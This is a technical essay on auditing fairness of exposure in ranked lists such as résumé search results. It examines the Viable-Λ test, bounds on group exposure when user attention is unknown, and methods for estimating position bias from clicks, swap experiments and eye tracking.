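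Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge that every ranking is fair if users see all the results. So the 8% of résumé lists that failed "regardless of the distribution function" must have failed across a limited range of distributions that excluded nearly even attention. The paper gives a range for the analysis with nine values but doesn't give one for the 8% result. If the range was the same, and the average number of results viewed is taken to be 1/λ, the smallest λ for a list of 100 was 0.02.

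One could defend that limit by arguing that few recruiters read the hundredth résumé as carefully as the first, but this defence needs evidence about recruiters, which an outside auditor lacks. A target set independently of the list removes part of the difficulty. If the target is 50% and women make up 30% of the list, they fall 20 percentage points short when attention is spread evenly across the list.

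### How much could chance explain?

The threshold of one standard error corresponds to 68% confidence, which is low for an accusation of bias. The standard error is also the wrong measure for this target, because it describes uncertainty about how many women are qualified. When the target is the share of women in the list itself, the number of women is fixed and only their order can vary by chance.

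The effect of this mismatch depends on λ. The table uses a randomly ordered list of 100 people, 40 of them women. The threshold for this list is always 4.9 points.

| λ | Typical chance variation in women's exposure (standard deviation) | Random lists that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.7 points | almost none |
| 0.02 | 2.8 points | about 8% |
| 0.05 | 6.2 points | about 43% |
| 0.1 | 10.2 points | about 63% |
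| 0.5 | 28 points | about 90% |

A list fails the whole test only if it fails at every allowed λ, so the overall failure rate can't exceed the rate at the smallest allowed λ. If the smallest allowed λ was 0.02, a site that ordered résumés at random would fail in at most about 8% of lists at one standard error and in almost none at two. These rates are very close to the real site's, so the headline figures don't show that the site treated either group worse than a random order would.

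The imbalance between women and men is slightly better evidence. About 33 lists failed, and roughly two thirds of those were unfair to women. If each failed list were equally likely to be unfair to women or to men, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve. Lists for similar jobs may also share candidates, which would weaken the evidence further.

*hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem for top-k shares. It flags a ranking only if its composition would be unlikely when candidates are drawn at random, without replacement, from a pool of fixed size. The usual binomial calculation assumes that the chance of drawing a woman never changes, so it becomes noticeably wrong once the selection exceeds about 10% of the pool. In the résumé case, the list is the whole pool, which is far above that threshold.

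An auditor could fix the Viable-Λ test in a similar way. A program would shuffle each list thousands of times, search the same range of λ for each shuffle, and record how close the shuffled list came to the target. The real list would count as unfair only if it ended up farther from the target than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. This would correct the threshold, but the auditor would still have to justify the range of λ.

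### One curve for everyone

Suppose half of recruiters read with λ = 0.5 and the other half with λ = 0.02. On a list of 100 profiles, the first gets about 26% of the combined attention. A single geometric curve with the same average depth gives it about 5%. An auditor who asked recruiters only how far down they read on average could choose a sensible-looking λ and badly underestimate how much attention the first profile gets.

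Real pages also have features that a smooth curve misses. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite research in which the last result on a page got more clicks than the one above it, and attention dropped sharply at each page break. Search engines add answer boxes and group results by type. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points out that a striking item can attract more attention than expected for its position.

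The test allows families with more parameters, which could describe such pages better. But without data on users, a more flexible family also makes the test more lenient, because it gives a list more ways to pass.

### Why its authors don't call it an audit

Sapiezynski and colleagues write that their work "should not be seen as an audit study" and that they don't claim any of the three services is biased. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

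1. Whether a group gets its target share of exposure depends on how users distribute their attention.
2. That distribution varies with the design of the page and with the task. People may look at a few web results but at dozens of résumés.
3. Outsiders seldom know it. Operators keep click data to themselves, clicks only approximate what people see, and an eye-tracking study of one site may not apply to another.
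4. Outsiders therefore have to assume a distribution, and a different assumption can reverse the verdict.

They conclude that one can be certain about bias only by knowing how users actually distribute their attention, so they offer the metric to operators and internal auditors, who are better placed to know this.

The argument holds for "medicare reform" and the ten engineers, but not for every list, because changing the assumption about attention doesn't always change the answer. "Financial regulation" was neutral on every attention curve the researchers tried. The test is meant to find lists that fail under every plausible attention distribution, so it would have little point if a verdict always required the true one.

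Operators, too, have to estimate the distribution, for instance with the eye tracking or swap experiments that *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions. They would also have to choose a target, and in the dating case that choice alone changed the verdict.

An outsider can still report a conditional result, for example that women reach their target only if recruiters read fewer than three profiles or all ten. This does not establish bias, but it is a specific claim that the operator can confirm or deny.

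### What happens after the operator fixes the list?

An operator that knows λ can reorder the results until each group gets its target share, but the new order may change how users read them. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an experiment with reshuffled Google results in which people still mostly clicked near the top, but some shifted their attention lower. They propose that the operator repeatedly measure attention and reorder the results.

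One of their examples shows why a single correction may not last. They rank five members of group A and five of group B to be fair at λ = 0.5, with one member of A first, then all five of B, then the other four of A. Group A gets about 51% of the exposure, close to its target of 50%. If users respond by reading further, so that λ falls to 0.1, A's exposure drops to 43%. The operator would then have to rearrange the list, and users might respond again.

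In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), a theoretical model, users treat a high position as evidence that a result is relevant. If an operator starts reordering results for other reasons, position becomes weaker evidence, and a sensible user might search further down. How users respond could also vary by job. In an experiment reported in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, 1,079 people picked candidates from ranked lists. Fairer rankings improved outcomes for minority candidates, but the size of the improvement depended on the job and the candidates' profiles. A hiring site might therefore need a separate loop for each kind of job.

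Sapiezynski and colleagues didn't test the loop and don't claim that it would stabilize. Rotating candidates is less fragile. If an operator puts people in a new random order for every search, each position eventually holds every group in proportion, so the total attention each group receives is fair however attention is distributed across positions. But few operators would accept a random order, because it ignores relevance. Rotation leaves the quality of the results unchanged only when the rotated candidates are equally relevant. Biega and colleagues found that when no two candidates tied on relevance, any gain in fairness made the ranking worse for the people searching.

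## What follows when attention is unknown?

An auditor who knows nothing about how recruiters read can still assume that no position gets more attention than the one above it. This is false for some page layouts, but for a plain list it is a much weaker assumption than any particular attention curve. It allows attention to halve at every position, stay level for the whole page or stop after three results. The auditor can then calculate the highest and lowest exposure a group could have, and sometimes those limits show which group a list favors.

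### Rearranging the sum

A group's exposure is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ, the sum of each position's attention weight times the label of the person there. Each weight equals the sum of the drops in attention from that position down. For example, w₃ = (w₃ − w₄) + (w₄ − w₅) + … + (wₙ − wₙ₊₁), where wₙ₊₁ = 0 because nothing follows the last result.

A woman at position 3 therefore collects the drop after position 3 and every later drop. Seen from the other side, the drop after position k counts once for each woman in the first k positions. If pₖ is women's top-k share, there are k·pₖ of them, so

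exposure = Σ k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)·pₖ, added up over k from 1 to n.

None of the coefficients k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁) is negative, because attention never rises down the list. They must also add up to 1, because if everyone on the list were a woman, every top-k share would be 100% and so would women's exposure. Women's exposure is therefore a weighted average of their top-k shares, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

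The coefficient for k is the share of attention that comes from recruiters who read the first k profiles with equal care and then stop. With λ = 0.5, about 25% comes from recruiters who read one profile, 25% from those who read two and 19% from those who read three. Jankowski and Wellner (2009), in *Estimation of a Discrete Monotone Distribution*, give the same decomposition for any decreasing distribution. They also note that, as a consequence, position k can never have more than 1/k of the total, so the person at rank 10 gets at most 10% of the attention.

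Some recruiters can start at the bottom of the page, as long as all recruiters' combined attention never increases from one position to the next one down.

Both ends of the range are attainable. If every recruiter reads exactly k profiles, exposure equals the top-k share for that k, and k could be the value with the smallest or largest share. More generally, a weighted sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights, a fact that *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights* (Llamazares, 2024) uses for elections. Narrowing the range requires further assumptions or information.

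### Which way does the list lean?

If women hold ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10, their share of the top k profiles is lowest at k = 7 (14%) and highest at k = 1 (100%). Their share of exposure could be anywhere between those two values, so an audit can't determine whether it is above or below a 40% target. The lower end would require every recruiter to read exactly seven profiles, which is hard to believe.

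If the woman at rank 1 moves down to rank 5, women hold ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10. Their top-k share is 0% for the first four ranks and never exceeds 40%. Under every attention model that fits the assumption, women get at most their target share of attention, and they reach it only if recruiters read all ten profiles with equal care. Without data on attention, the auditor can state the direction of any bias but not its size, which could be anything up to 40 percentage points.

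With an outside target of 50%, the same list would fail under every such model, by at least 10 points. If the target is instead the group's share of the whole list, an auditor can't show that the list fails under every model, because that share is itself one of the top-k shares. The auditor can then rule out bias in one direction but can't prove bias in the other.

Four women and six men can fill ten places in 210 different patterns. If attention never increases down the list, women always receive at most 40% of the exposure in 23 of these patterns and at least 40% in another 23. In the remaining 164, their share could be above or below 40%, depending on how attention is distributed. So for a list in random order, the assumption determines the direction of the disparity only about 22% of the time. A ranker that strongly favors one group should produce clear cases more often.

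Auditors can also use top-k shares to compare two lists, such as those from before and after an operator changes its ranker. If the new list has at least as many women in the first k places for every k, it gives women at least as much exposure under every decreasing attention model. For example, women at ranks 4, 7, 8 and 10 get at least as much exposure as women at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10. The comparison with women at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 is inconclusive, because that list gives women more exposure if recruiters stop after one profile and less if they stop after seven.

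### A little more knowledge

The list with a woman in first place is undetermined because some recruiters might read only one or two profiles. If the auditor learns that recruiters give at least the first five profiles equal attention, the coefficients for k = 1 to 4 are zero. The largest remaining top-k share is then 40%, so women can no longer exceed their target. For this list, equal attention to the first three would be enough. Across all 210 patterns, equal attention to the first five determines the direction in 104 cases, up from 46 without this information.

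An estimate for the top position alone helps less. If the first profile gets 30% of the attention, the women get that 30% plus whatever goes to ranks 8 to 10. Those ranks get nothing if recruiters never read that far. They get the most, 23%, if ranks 2 to 10 split the remaining attention evenly. The range for the women's total shrinks to between 30% and 53%, which still includes their target. But if the first profile gets more than 40%, women are above their target regardless of how recruiters read the rest.

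Another possible assumption is that the drops in attention never get bigger further down the list. Both geometric attention and the usual logarithmic discount behave this way. Mathematicians call such a sequence convex, and *Estimation of a discrete probability under constraint of k-monotony* (2016) describes convex distributions as mixtures of triangular ones. The corresponding extreme readers give each profile less attention than the last, in equal steps down to zero. The table shows what this adds for lists of ten. (It ignores the drop after the tenth profile, so even attention still counts as convex.)

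| Women's ranks | Exposure if attention never rises | Exposure if the drops also never grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 9, 10 | 14% to 100% | 25% to 100% |
| 2, 8, 9, 10 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 40% |
| 2, 4, 7, 9 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 40% |
| 5, 8, 9, 10 | 0% to 40% | 0% to 40% |

The extra assumption determines the direction for the two middle lists, but it is stronger than it looks. A recruiter who reads five profiles carefully and then closes the page violates it, as does a sharp fall in attention at a page break. An auditor also can't usefully combine it with the assumption that the first few results get equal attention, because if the first drop is zero and later drops can't be bigger, every result gets the same attention.

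An auditor could get a single number by taking the centre of the allowed set. Llamazares discusses such "surrogate weights" for elections. Here the centre gives every depth from one to ten the same coefficient, and women at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 get 36% of the exposure. That looks like a small shortfall, but it assumes that the groups of recruiters who stop at each depth contribute equally to total attention, and the auditor has no evidence for this.

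### Why a proportionate list can fail

An operator might try to keep women at 40% of the first k results for every k, but 40% of k is usually not a whole number, so it has to round. With ten candidates, the closest it can get is to put women at ranks 2, 4, 7 and 9. They then get 39.8% of the exposure if λ = 0.1, 32% if λ = 0.5, and none if recruiters look only at the first result. Some services come close to that last case. *Equity of Attention* includes a model in which the top-ranked person gets all the attention, because systems such as Uber show the searcher only one match by default.

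Only one person can hold first place, so a group's top-1 share in a single list is either 0% or 100% when group labels are certain. The range of possible exposure therefore always reaches one of those extremes, and no single list with members of both groups can be fair under every decreasing attention model.

The rearranged sum also puts a limit on how much rounding can matter. In the list above, the number of women in the first k places never differs from the ideal by more than 0.4 of a person. All the drops in attention add up to w₁, the weight of the first position, so the women's exposure can't differ from 40% by more than 0.4 × w₁. The gap could be as large as 20 percentage points if the first result gets half the attention, but it is less than 1 point if the first result gets 2%, as it might in a long list that people read deeply.

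*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) describes group fairness as typically requiring the top k positions, for any k, to contain enough members of protected groups. A minimum share at every depth also sets a minimum for exposure under any model in which attention decreases with rank, apart from rounding. Sapiezynski and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that such rules ignore attention, since any order that meets the minimum at each rank satisfies them. But the rule can't protect a group when nearly everyone looks only at the top result.

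### Averages over many lists

The derivation also works for averages over many lists if every list gets the same attention distribution. The average top-k share then replaces pₖ, and the group's average exposure lies between the smallest and largest of these averages across values of k.

Averaging over several searches can remove the problem that only one person can hold first place in a ranking. Suppose a ranking of ten people has women at ranks 2, 4, 7 and 9, and with each new search everyone moves down one place and the last person moves to the top. Over five searches, each position holds a woman twice. Every average top-k share is therefore 40%, and the range shrinks to that single value.

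The result fails when attention varies with the query. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) includes a reader model where this happens, because people may stop after a relevant result. Attention still falls with rank within each list, so the range for a single list remains valid. But people stop sooner on some lists than on others, and the lists where they stop sooner may place women at different ranks than the other lists do.

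Suppose recruiters run two searches equally often, and each returns ten profiles. Women hold ranks 1 to 4 in the first search and ranks 7 to 10 in the second. If recruiters read both lists the same way, women's average share of exposure would be between 33% and 50%. But recruiters might read all ten profiles in the first search and only the top four in the second. Women would then get 40% and 0% of the exposure, an average of 20%. If recruiters instead read the top four in the first search and all ten in the second, women would get 100% and 40%, an average of 70%.

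An auditor who suspects such differences can instead average the smallest top-k share from each list, then do the same with the largest. This gives a range of 20% to 70%, which is wider but still valid. The averages should also give more weight to searches that more people see, but outsiders seldom know how many people see each one.

### Voting, dominance and partial identification

The closest published equivalent seems to come from voting theory. In many elections and sports, a candidate gets points for each position in each voter's ranking, and the choice of points can decide who wins. *Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights* (Viappiani, 2018) rewrites a candidate's score as a weighted average of cumulative ranks, meaning the number of times the candidate came in position k or better. The algebra is the same as for exposure. If one candidate's cumulative ranks are at least as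 large as another's at every k, the first scores at least as well under any set of points that never increases from one position to the next.

In one of Viappiani's examples, eight voters rank four candidates. Candidate A finishes in each position twice, while candidate D finishes first four times and last four times. Either can score higher, depending on how many points each position is worth. If the points form a convex sequence, meaning that the drop from one position to the next never gets larger further down the ranking, D always scores at least as high as A.

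Viappiani relates the basic comparison to first-order stochastic dominance, in which one distribution gives at least as good an average result as another for everyone who prefers more to less, whatever their exact preferences. In a ranking, the attention model takes the place of the preferences. Women's share of attention can't exceed their share of the list if, at every depth, the fraction of all women who have appeared is no larger than the fraction of all candidates who have. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities*, an older work in decision analysis, takes a similar approach, using inequalities between probabilities to partially order options when the exact probabilities are unknown.

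The Viable-Λ test passes a list if any allowed attention model makes it fair. In 1990, Cook and Kress proposed a similar method for voting, which judges each candidate by the set of points most favorable to that candidate. Viappiani (2020), in *Robust Winner Determination in Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights*, considers this too optimistic, because a candidate may do very well under some sets of points and very badly under others. Likewise, a list that passes the Viable-Λ test may be very unfair under other allowed attention models. Auditors could show this by reporting the list's worst result as well as its best.

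Search researchers have also tried to avoid assuming that all users behave the same way. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a smooth discount can be read as an average over different user behaviors, but that this average relies on strong assumptions about how common each behavior is. It instead compares two systems by modeling which one different groups of users would prefer. The study concerns the quality of results, not fairness to the people ranked.

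Econometricians would call the women's exposure partially identified, because even unlimited data on the order of the results would only narrow it to a range. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, apply the same idea to a different question, whether a ranker puts candidates with better expected outcomes first regardless of group. They assume that higher positions matter more to the ranker, but not how much more. From this they derive a set of inequalities and prove that these are the only testable implications when the auditor sees just outcomes and group membership by rank. A ranker with a small enough bias can satisfy all the inequalities, so the test could miss the bias even with unlimited data.

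### More lists reduce a different uncertainty

The range of 14% to 100% for a single list contains no sampling error, because the auditor has seen all ten candidates. Repeating the search and getting the same list would not change the range. Sampling error arises when the auditor wants to know how the site behaves in general but has collected only some of its lists.

Suppose every list on a site has four women among ten candidates. In the long run, a woman comes first in 30% of lists, and women's average top-k share rises steadily from 30% to 40% as k increases from one to ten. With a common attention distribution, women's average exposure is between 30% and 40%. An auditor with 100 independent lists would estimate the lower end with a standard error of about 4.6 points. With 10,000 lists, the standard error falls to about half a point, but the range is still 10 points wide, and narrowing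 it would require information about how recruiters read the lists.

Sapiezynski and colleagues don't fully separate uncertainty about λ from the error caused by randomized results. They say that limiting λ to realistic values increases the statistical power of their test. Statistical power is usually associated with larger samples, but collecting more rankings can't narrow the range of λ. They do note that unlimited queries would let an auditor make the error from randomized results as small as desired.

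Estimating attention from data would introduce sampling error. In a simulation by Jankowski and Wellner, 100 draws from an even distribution over six values, each with a true share of 16.7%, gave proportions ranging from 11% to 22%. When they required that the estimated shares never rise from one value to the next, the estimates became 20% for the first value and 16% for each of the others, which is much closer to the truth. So assuming that attention never rises down a ranking can also help an auditor who has only a little data on attention.

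Small samples also bias the ends of the range. The smallest of ten noisy averages tends to be too low and the largest too high, so a site that ordered people at random could seem to favor one group at some depth. An auditor therefore shouldn't test each depth separately and report the worst one. Roth and colleagues face the same issue with their inequalities and recommend joint tests, which account for the number of comparisons.

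## How can user attention be measured, and by whom?

A click log records what people clicked and where it appeared on the page, but not what they looked at. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) tracked people's eyes on Google result pages. On average, people's eyes paused about 84 times per page, but in 97% of cases they clicked only once.

Clicks also depend on how good the results are. A competent ranker puts better items near the top, so the top would get more clicks even from people who read everything. Click rates by position therefore tend to exaggerate how much attention the top gets. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018), Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues compared several estimates of position bias in Google Drive's search with the results of an experiment, and raw click rates were the furthest from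 the experimental results.

### Separating attention from appeal

Most methods start from the position-based model. Each position has a looking probability, the chance that a user looks there. Each item has an appeal, the chance that a user who looks at it will click. Then

click rate = looking probability × appeal.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) says the position-based click model remains relevant because it is simple and effective, but warns that many different parameter values can usually explain the same clicks equally well.

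If profile A always comes first, profile B always comes second, and recruiters click each of them 20% of the time, at least two explanations fit the clicks perfectly. Recruiters may always look at the first position and look at the second 50% of the time, in which case A's appeal is 0.2 and B's is 0.4. Or they may always look at both, in which case both appeals are 0.2. A million more searches in the same order wouldn't help to choose between these explanations, so the looking probabilities are, in statistical terms, not identified.

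If recruiters always look at the first position, the probability that they look at the second could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. If B, the second of the two candidates, is the only woman, her share of exposure could be anywhere from 17% to 50%.

Swapping the profiles shows which explanation is correct, because the explanations predict different click rates for the new order. The table also includes the cascade model, in which people read from the top, click the first item that appeals to them and leave.

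| Explanation | A first, B second | B's clicks after moving to first | A's clicks after moving to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based, second position gets half the looks | 20% each | 40% | 10% |
| Position-based, both positions get equal looks | 20% each | 20% | 20% |
| Cascade | 20% each | 25% | 15% |

Under the position-based model, we can estimate how much attention one position gets relative to another from the click rates of a single profile shown in both. If profile A's click rate falls from 20% to 10% when it moves from the first position to the second, people look at the second position half as often as the first. A's appeal is the same in both positions, so it cancels out of the ratio.

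This method gives only the ratio of the probabilities of looking at each position. If recruiters looked at the first position with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, appeals of 0.25 and 0.5 would produce the same click rates as probabilities of 1 and 0.5 with appeals of 0.2 and 0.4. Clicks therefore can't show whether a fifth of recruiters ignored the page. This doesn't matter for exposure, because the weights have to add up to 1, so the first position gets two thirds of the attention and the second gets one third in both cases.

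The cascade model gives an answer without a swap because it ties attention to appeal. Only the 80% of recruiters who didn't click A look at B, so B's appeal must be 0.25 for 20% of all recruiters to click it. If every item had the same appeal λ, the probability of looking would fall by that fraction at each position, which is geometric attention. The answer is reliable only if recruiters do read down the list and stop at their first click, as the model assumes.

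A swap can also show that a model is wrong. In the cascade row, A keeps 75% of its clicks in the lower position and B keeps 80%. Under the position-based model, these two figures must be equal. An operator who averaged them would get a plausible number and miss the problem.

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations of the clicks. Simple position models fitted poorly, and the cascade model best explained clicks at the top few ranks. Many later methods still assume the position-based model.

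### Which positions have to trade places?

An operator doesn't have to move every item through every position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, explain a result by Chen and others about which swaps are enough. Positions can be drawn as dots, with a line between two dots if at least one item has appeared in both positions. Clicks can determine all the attention ratios between positions only if the lines connect every dot to every other, directly or through other dots.

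If a ranker shuffled people within ranks 1 to 5 and within ranks 6 to 10, but never between the two groups, the operator could learn how the attention at rank 8 compares with that at rank 10, but not how either compares with rank 1. The comparison with rank 1 is the one that matters for the list with women at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10.

Similar items can sometimes stand in for swaps. If two engineers with nearly identical profiles appear at ranks 2 and 7, the difference in their clicks is evidence about the positions. Hager and colleagues prove that this works approximately if profiles at different ranks overlap enough and if small differences between profiles cause only small differences in appeal. In a simulation with a million user sessions, they recovered the true position bias from a ranker that never varied its order. (Their model adds a position score to an item score and converts the sum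 into a click probability. The position scores translate into ratios of looking probabilities only approximately, and best when click rates are low.)

In that simulation, the model matched the simulated users perfectly. The estimates went wrong when the researchers left some of the ranker's information out of the model, and the error grew as the ranking order varied less. A hiring site could easily have this problem. If the ranker uses data on which candidates a recruiter has contacted before and the analyst doesn't have that data, candidates near the top get extra clicks for a reason the analyst can't see, and the analyst attributes those clicks to position.

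### What operators can do

The most direct method of measuring attention is to swap results at random. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. Before each page appeared, the software swapped the top document with the one at a random rank from 1 to 21. They then divided the top documents' click rate at each rank by their click rate at rank 1. The lowest ratio was about 0.12, so people looked at that rank about an eighth as often as at the top.

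The engine was small, and the ratios were noisy. The researchers used three weeks of ordinary logs, which held about 7,200 clicks. To smooth the ratios, they blended in the overall click rate at each rank, so the smoothed ratios partly reflect how appealing the results were. They didn't measure anything below rank 21 and assumed that lower ranks got the same attention as rank 21.

Auditors need to measure attention between the top and bottom of a list as well as at the ends, because the shape of the curve affects the result. Attention at rank 21 is about 12% of its value at rank 1 whether it drops by 10% at each position or is proportional to 1/rank^0.7. But if women hold ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 on a list of ten, they get 35% of the exposure under the first curve and 41% under the second, so their share exceeds a 40% target only under the second.

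Swaps make the results worse for searchers, especially when the top result is moved far down the page. Swapping neighbouring results does less harm, and the operator can then multiply the ratios between neighbouring ranks to compare ranks further apart. For example, if rank 2 gets 60% of the looks that rank 1 gets, and rank 3 gets 80% of the looks that rank 2 gets, then rank 3 gets 48% of the looks that rank 1 gets. Errors in the ratios also compound, so the estimates for low ranks can be poor.

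Operators can use existing variation in rankings instead of deliberately swapping results. When a company tests a new ranker, it usually assigns users at random to the old version or the new one. If the old version puts a document at rank 2 and the new one puts it at rank 5, the rank at which a given user sees it is random. Agarwal and colleagues used such cases to estimate position bias. Their method requires knowing where each version would have put the document, but it doesn't require repeated queries. Users of both versions must make the same kinds of searches, which is harder to guarantee if the company ran the versions one after the other.

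An eleven-week test in 2018 compared two ways of measuring user attention by rank on a search engine for arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. About half of the 53,000 queries went to an experiment that swapped results between positions, and the rest went to three ordinary rankers. The attention curve estimated from the ordinary rankers lay mostly within the swap experiment's 95% confidence interval, and its own interval was narrower. It helped that the three rankers disagreed a lot, with about 93% of documents changing rank between them.

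The Google Drive test was harder because the two rankers returned the same top five results for 75% of the 877,689 queries it covered in two weeks. Those queries contributed nothing to the estimate. The estimate was still close to the one from a swap experiment, although the company had run that experiment at another time and with a different ranker.

Operators can also record how long results stay in view. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) describes logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The logs include the time people spent, whether a document scrolled off the screen and whether the person came back to the results after a click. Such records can set an upper limit on attention, since nobody reads a result that never came into view. But several results are usually on screen together, and the logs can't show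 which one the person was reading.

### What outsiders can do

Eye tracking directly measures where people look. Latifzadeh and colleagues recruited 47 people through the University of Luxembourg, paid them €20 each and asked them to imagine buying a particular product. Each person worked through about 60 saved Google pages and had up to a minute to click on something, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 150 times a second. The payments totalled €940, excluding equipment and the researchers' time. The study didn't need Google's logs because the pages were saved copies.

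Latifzadeh and colleagues define the attention to part of a page as its share of the total time that the eyes rested anywhere. The shares for the results in a list would be very close to the attention distribution that an exposure metric requires, and they involve no click model. The analysis concerns advertisements, but the team published the pages and the software, so an auditor could calculate the shares for ordinary results. Those shares might not apply to a hiring site, because the participants were 19 to 44 years old and were shopping on a desktop monitor, and a recruiter choosing an engineer may read very differently.

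Tracking the mouse is much cheaper than tracking the eyes, and researchers have often used the cursor's position to estimate where a user is looking. In this study, the cursor and the gaze point were on average 373 pixels apart on a screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, almost twice the distance in an earlier study. The gap was larger vertically than horizontally, which makes it harder to tell which rank a user is looking at, because results are stacked vertically.

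Auditors can also recruit volunteers to install a browser extension, as in the 2018 audit of partisan bias on Google, and the extension could log clicks and scrolling too. That audit's 187 participants would each have to make about 280 searches to match the arXiv experiment's 53,000 queries. People could realistically make that many searches on Google over several months, but not on a specialised hiring site.

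If a site personalises its results, an item ranks higher for the people who are most likely to click it. Comparing its clicks across the ranks at which panel members saw it would then exaggerate the effect of position. These differences in rank may resemble the variation that operators use to measure this effect, but only the operator knows which differences came from a random test.

An outsider who wants to randomize the order of results can build a copy of the results page and pay people to use it. The cost depends on the precision required. For profile A, with a click rate of 20% in first position and 10% in second, about 200 page views in each order would usually be enough to show that the second position gets fewer looks. Ruling out a ratio of 0.6 when the true ratio is 0.5 would take about 2,900 in each order. (Both figures assume independent page views, a 5% significance level and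 an 80% chance of success.) At the Luxembourg study's rate of about 60 pages for €20, the larger experiment would cost roughly €2,000 in payments for one pair of positions. Professional recruiters would charge more, and they might read less carefully with no real vacancy to fill.

### Do corrected clicks hold up on real logs?

Researchers estimate position bias mostly to train better rankers. If people look at position 5 one fifth as often as position 1, a common correction counts each click at position 5 five times. These corrections work well in simulations, but in the first tests on Baidu's logs, four standard methods did no better overall than ignoring position bias.

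Hager, Deffayet and colleagues repeated the tests with better models and about 1.8 million sessions of training data. They estimated position bias in four ways and got similar curves, all steep at the top. Correcting for this bias consistently improved predictions of clicks, but didn't consistently improve the rankings as judged by human experts. The choice of input data and training method mattered far more for those rankings. A standard formula that scores documents by matching words did better than every model they trained on clicks.

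The attention estimates may still have been right. The experts may have disagreed with the users about what was relevant. They also judged documents from much further down the rankings than the top ten that supplied the clicks. Neither explanation would cast doubt on the attention curve. But people may also behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows, in which case the curve itself would be suspect.

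Hager and colleagues think the Baidu data probably had enough variation to identify position bias, because the four estimates agreed. That agreement is more reassuring about the calculations than about attention, because all four methods assume the position-based model. The researchers also suspect that Baidu's software changed documents' ranks based on information they didn't have, rather than at random. If Baidu moved a document up whenever the context made it more useful, all four estimates could be wrong in the same way.

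An auditor using the usual methods would get no warning of this, because, as Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out, those methods return a single best estimate with no indication of how far to trust it. Agarwal and colleagues added confidence intervals by resampling the data, but such intervals cover only the chance variation in which queries were sampled, not the chance that the model is wrong. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead train a model to give a range of plausible values for each looking probability and each appeal. They acknowledge that, in theory, the training objective is highest when each range shrinks to a single point, so they treat the ranges as a useful approximation rather than an exact measure of uncertainty.

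### When clicks also decide merit

Some fairness metrics compare a group's exposure with its merit, and operators commonly infer merit from clicks. They divide an item's click rate by the probability that users look at its position, and treat the result as the item's relevance. The attention model then affects both the exposure and the merit estimates.

The two profiles with click rates of 20% could belong to a man, A, and a woman, B. An operator who assumes equal attention concludes that they have equal merit and exposure, and that the ranking is therefore perfectly fair. But if recruiters look at B's second position half as often as the first, she has twice A's merit and half his exposure, so she gets a quarter of his exposure per unit of merit. The attention ratio enters the calculation twice, so any error in it is squared. An operator who underestimates how steeply attention falls will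 overestimate B's exposure and underestimate her merit, and both mistakes make the ranking look fairer.

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, tested how well merit can be inferred from clicks, using two synthetic data sets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. They simulated users who clicked according to the position-based model, trained a ranker on the clicks and compared the inferred relevance with the true values. Items with higher true relevance scored higher on average, and the averages for whole groups were about right. But the correlation for individual items was only 0.09 to 0.27, far too weak to give each item exposure in proportion to its merit.

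The effect on group fairness scores was small. On one synthetic data set, the ratio of the two groups' exposure relative to relevance was 2.18 with true relevance and 2.21 with inferred relevance, where 1 would be parity. When Balagopalan and colleagues made the groups unequal in size, the difference between the two scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.12, and the system sometimes looked fairer than it was. These errors remained after the researchers corrected the clicks with looking probabilities estimated for the same kind of simulated user. The researchers didn't test what happens when an operator has the wrong attention curve, but the two-profile example suggests that this could cause much larger errors.

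Even a perfect attention curve wouldn't make clicks a reliable measure of merit. If recruiters are prejudiced and click on women less often, women get lower merit scores, and their low exposure then looks deserved. Candidates the site never displays get no clicks, so the operator has to guess their merit from similar candidates. Balagopalan and colleagues also ask whose interests the score represents, since a recruiter and a job seeker may value the same placement differently.

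### Do operators know the attention distribution?

Operators are better placed than outsiders to know the attention distribution, as Sapiezynski and colleagues argue, but they don't know it automatically. An operator whose ranker always gives the same order for the same search can have years of logs and still face the problem of the two profiles. It has to randomise the order of results, or save the results of random tests that it ran for other reasons. An organisation that rents its search software, like the Barcelona employment agency, may be unable to do either.

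An operator that has run such an experiment knows the position effect, which is the change in an item's clicks caused by moving it. Top results get more clicks partly because people look at them more, and partly because people trust the ranker to put good results there. Suppose recruiters look at the second position 80% as often as the first, but are 25% less likely to click on what they see there. A profile would then get 60% as many clicks in second position as in first. If the operator used clicks to measure attention, it would estimate that the second profile in a list of two gets 38% of the looks, when it gets 44%. Swaps alone can't separate trust from looking, but eye tracking can help.

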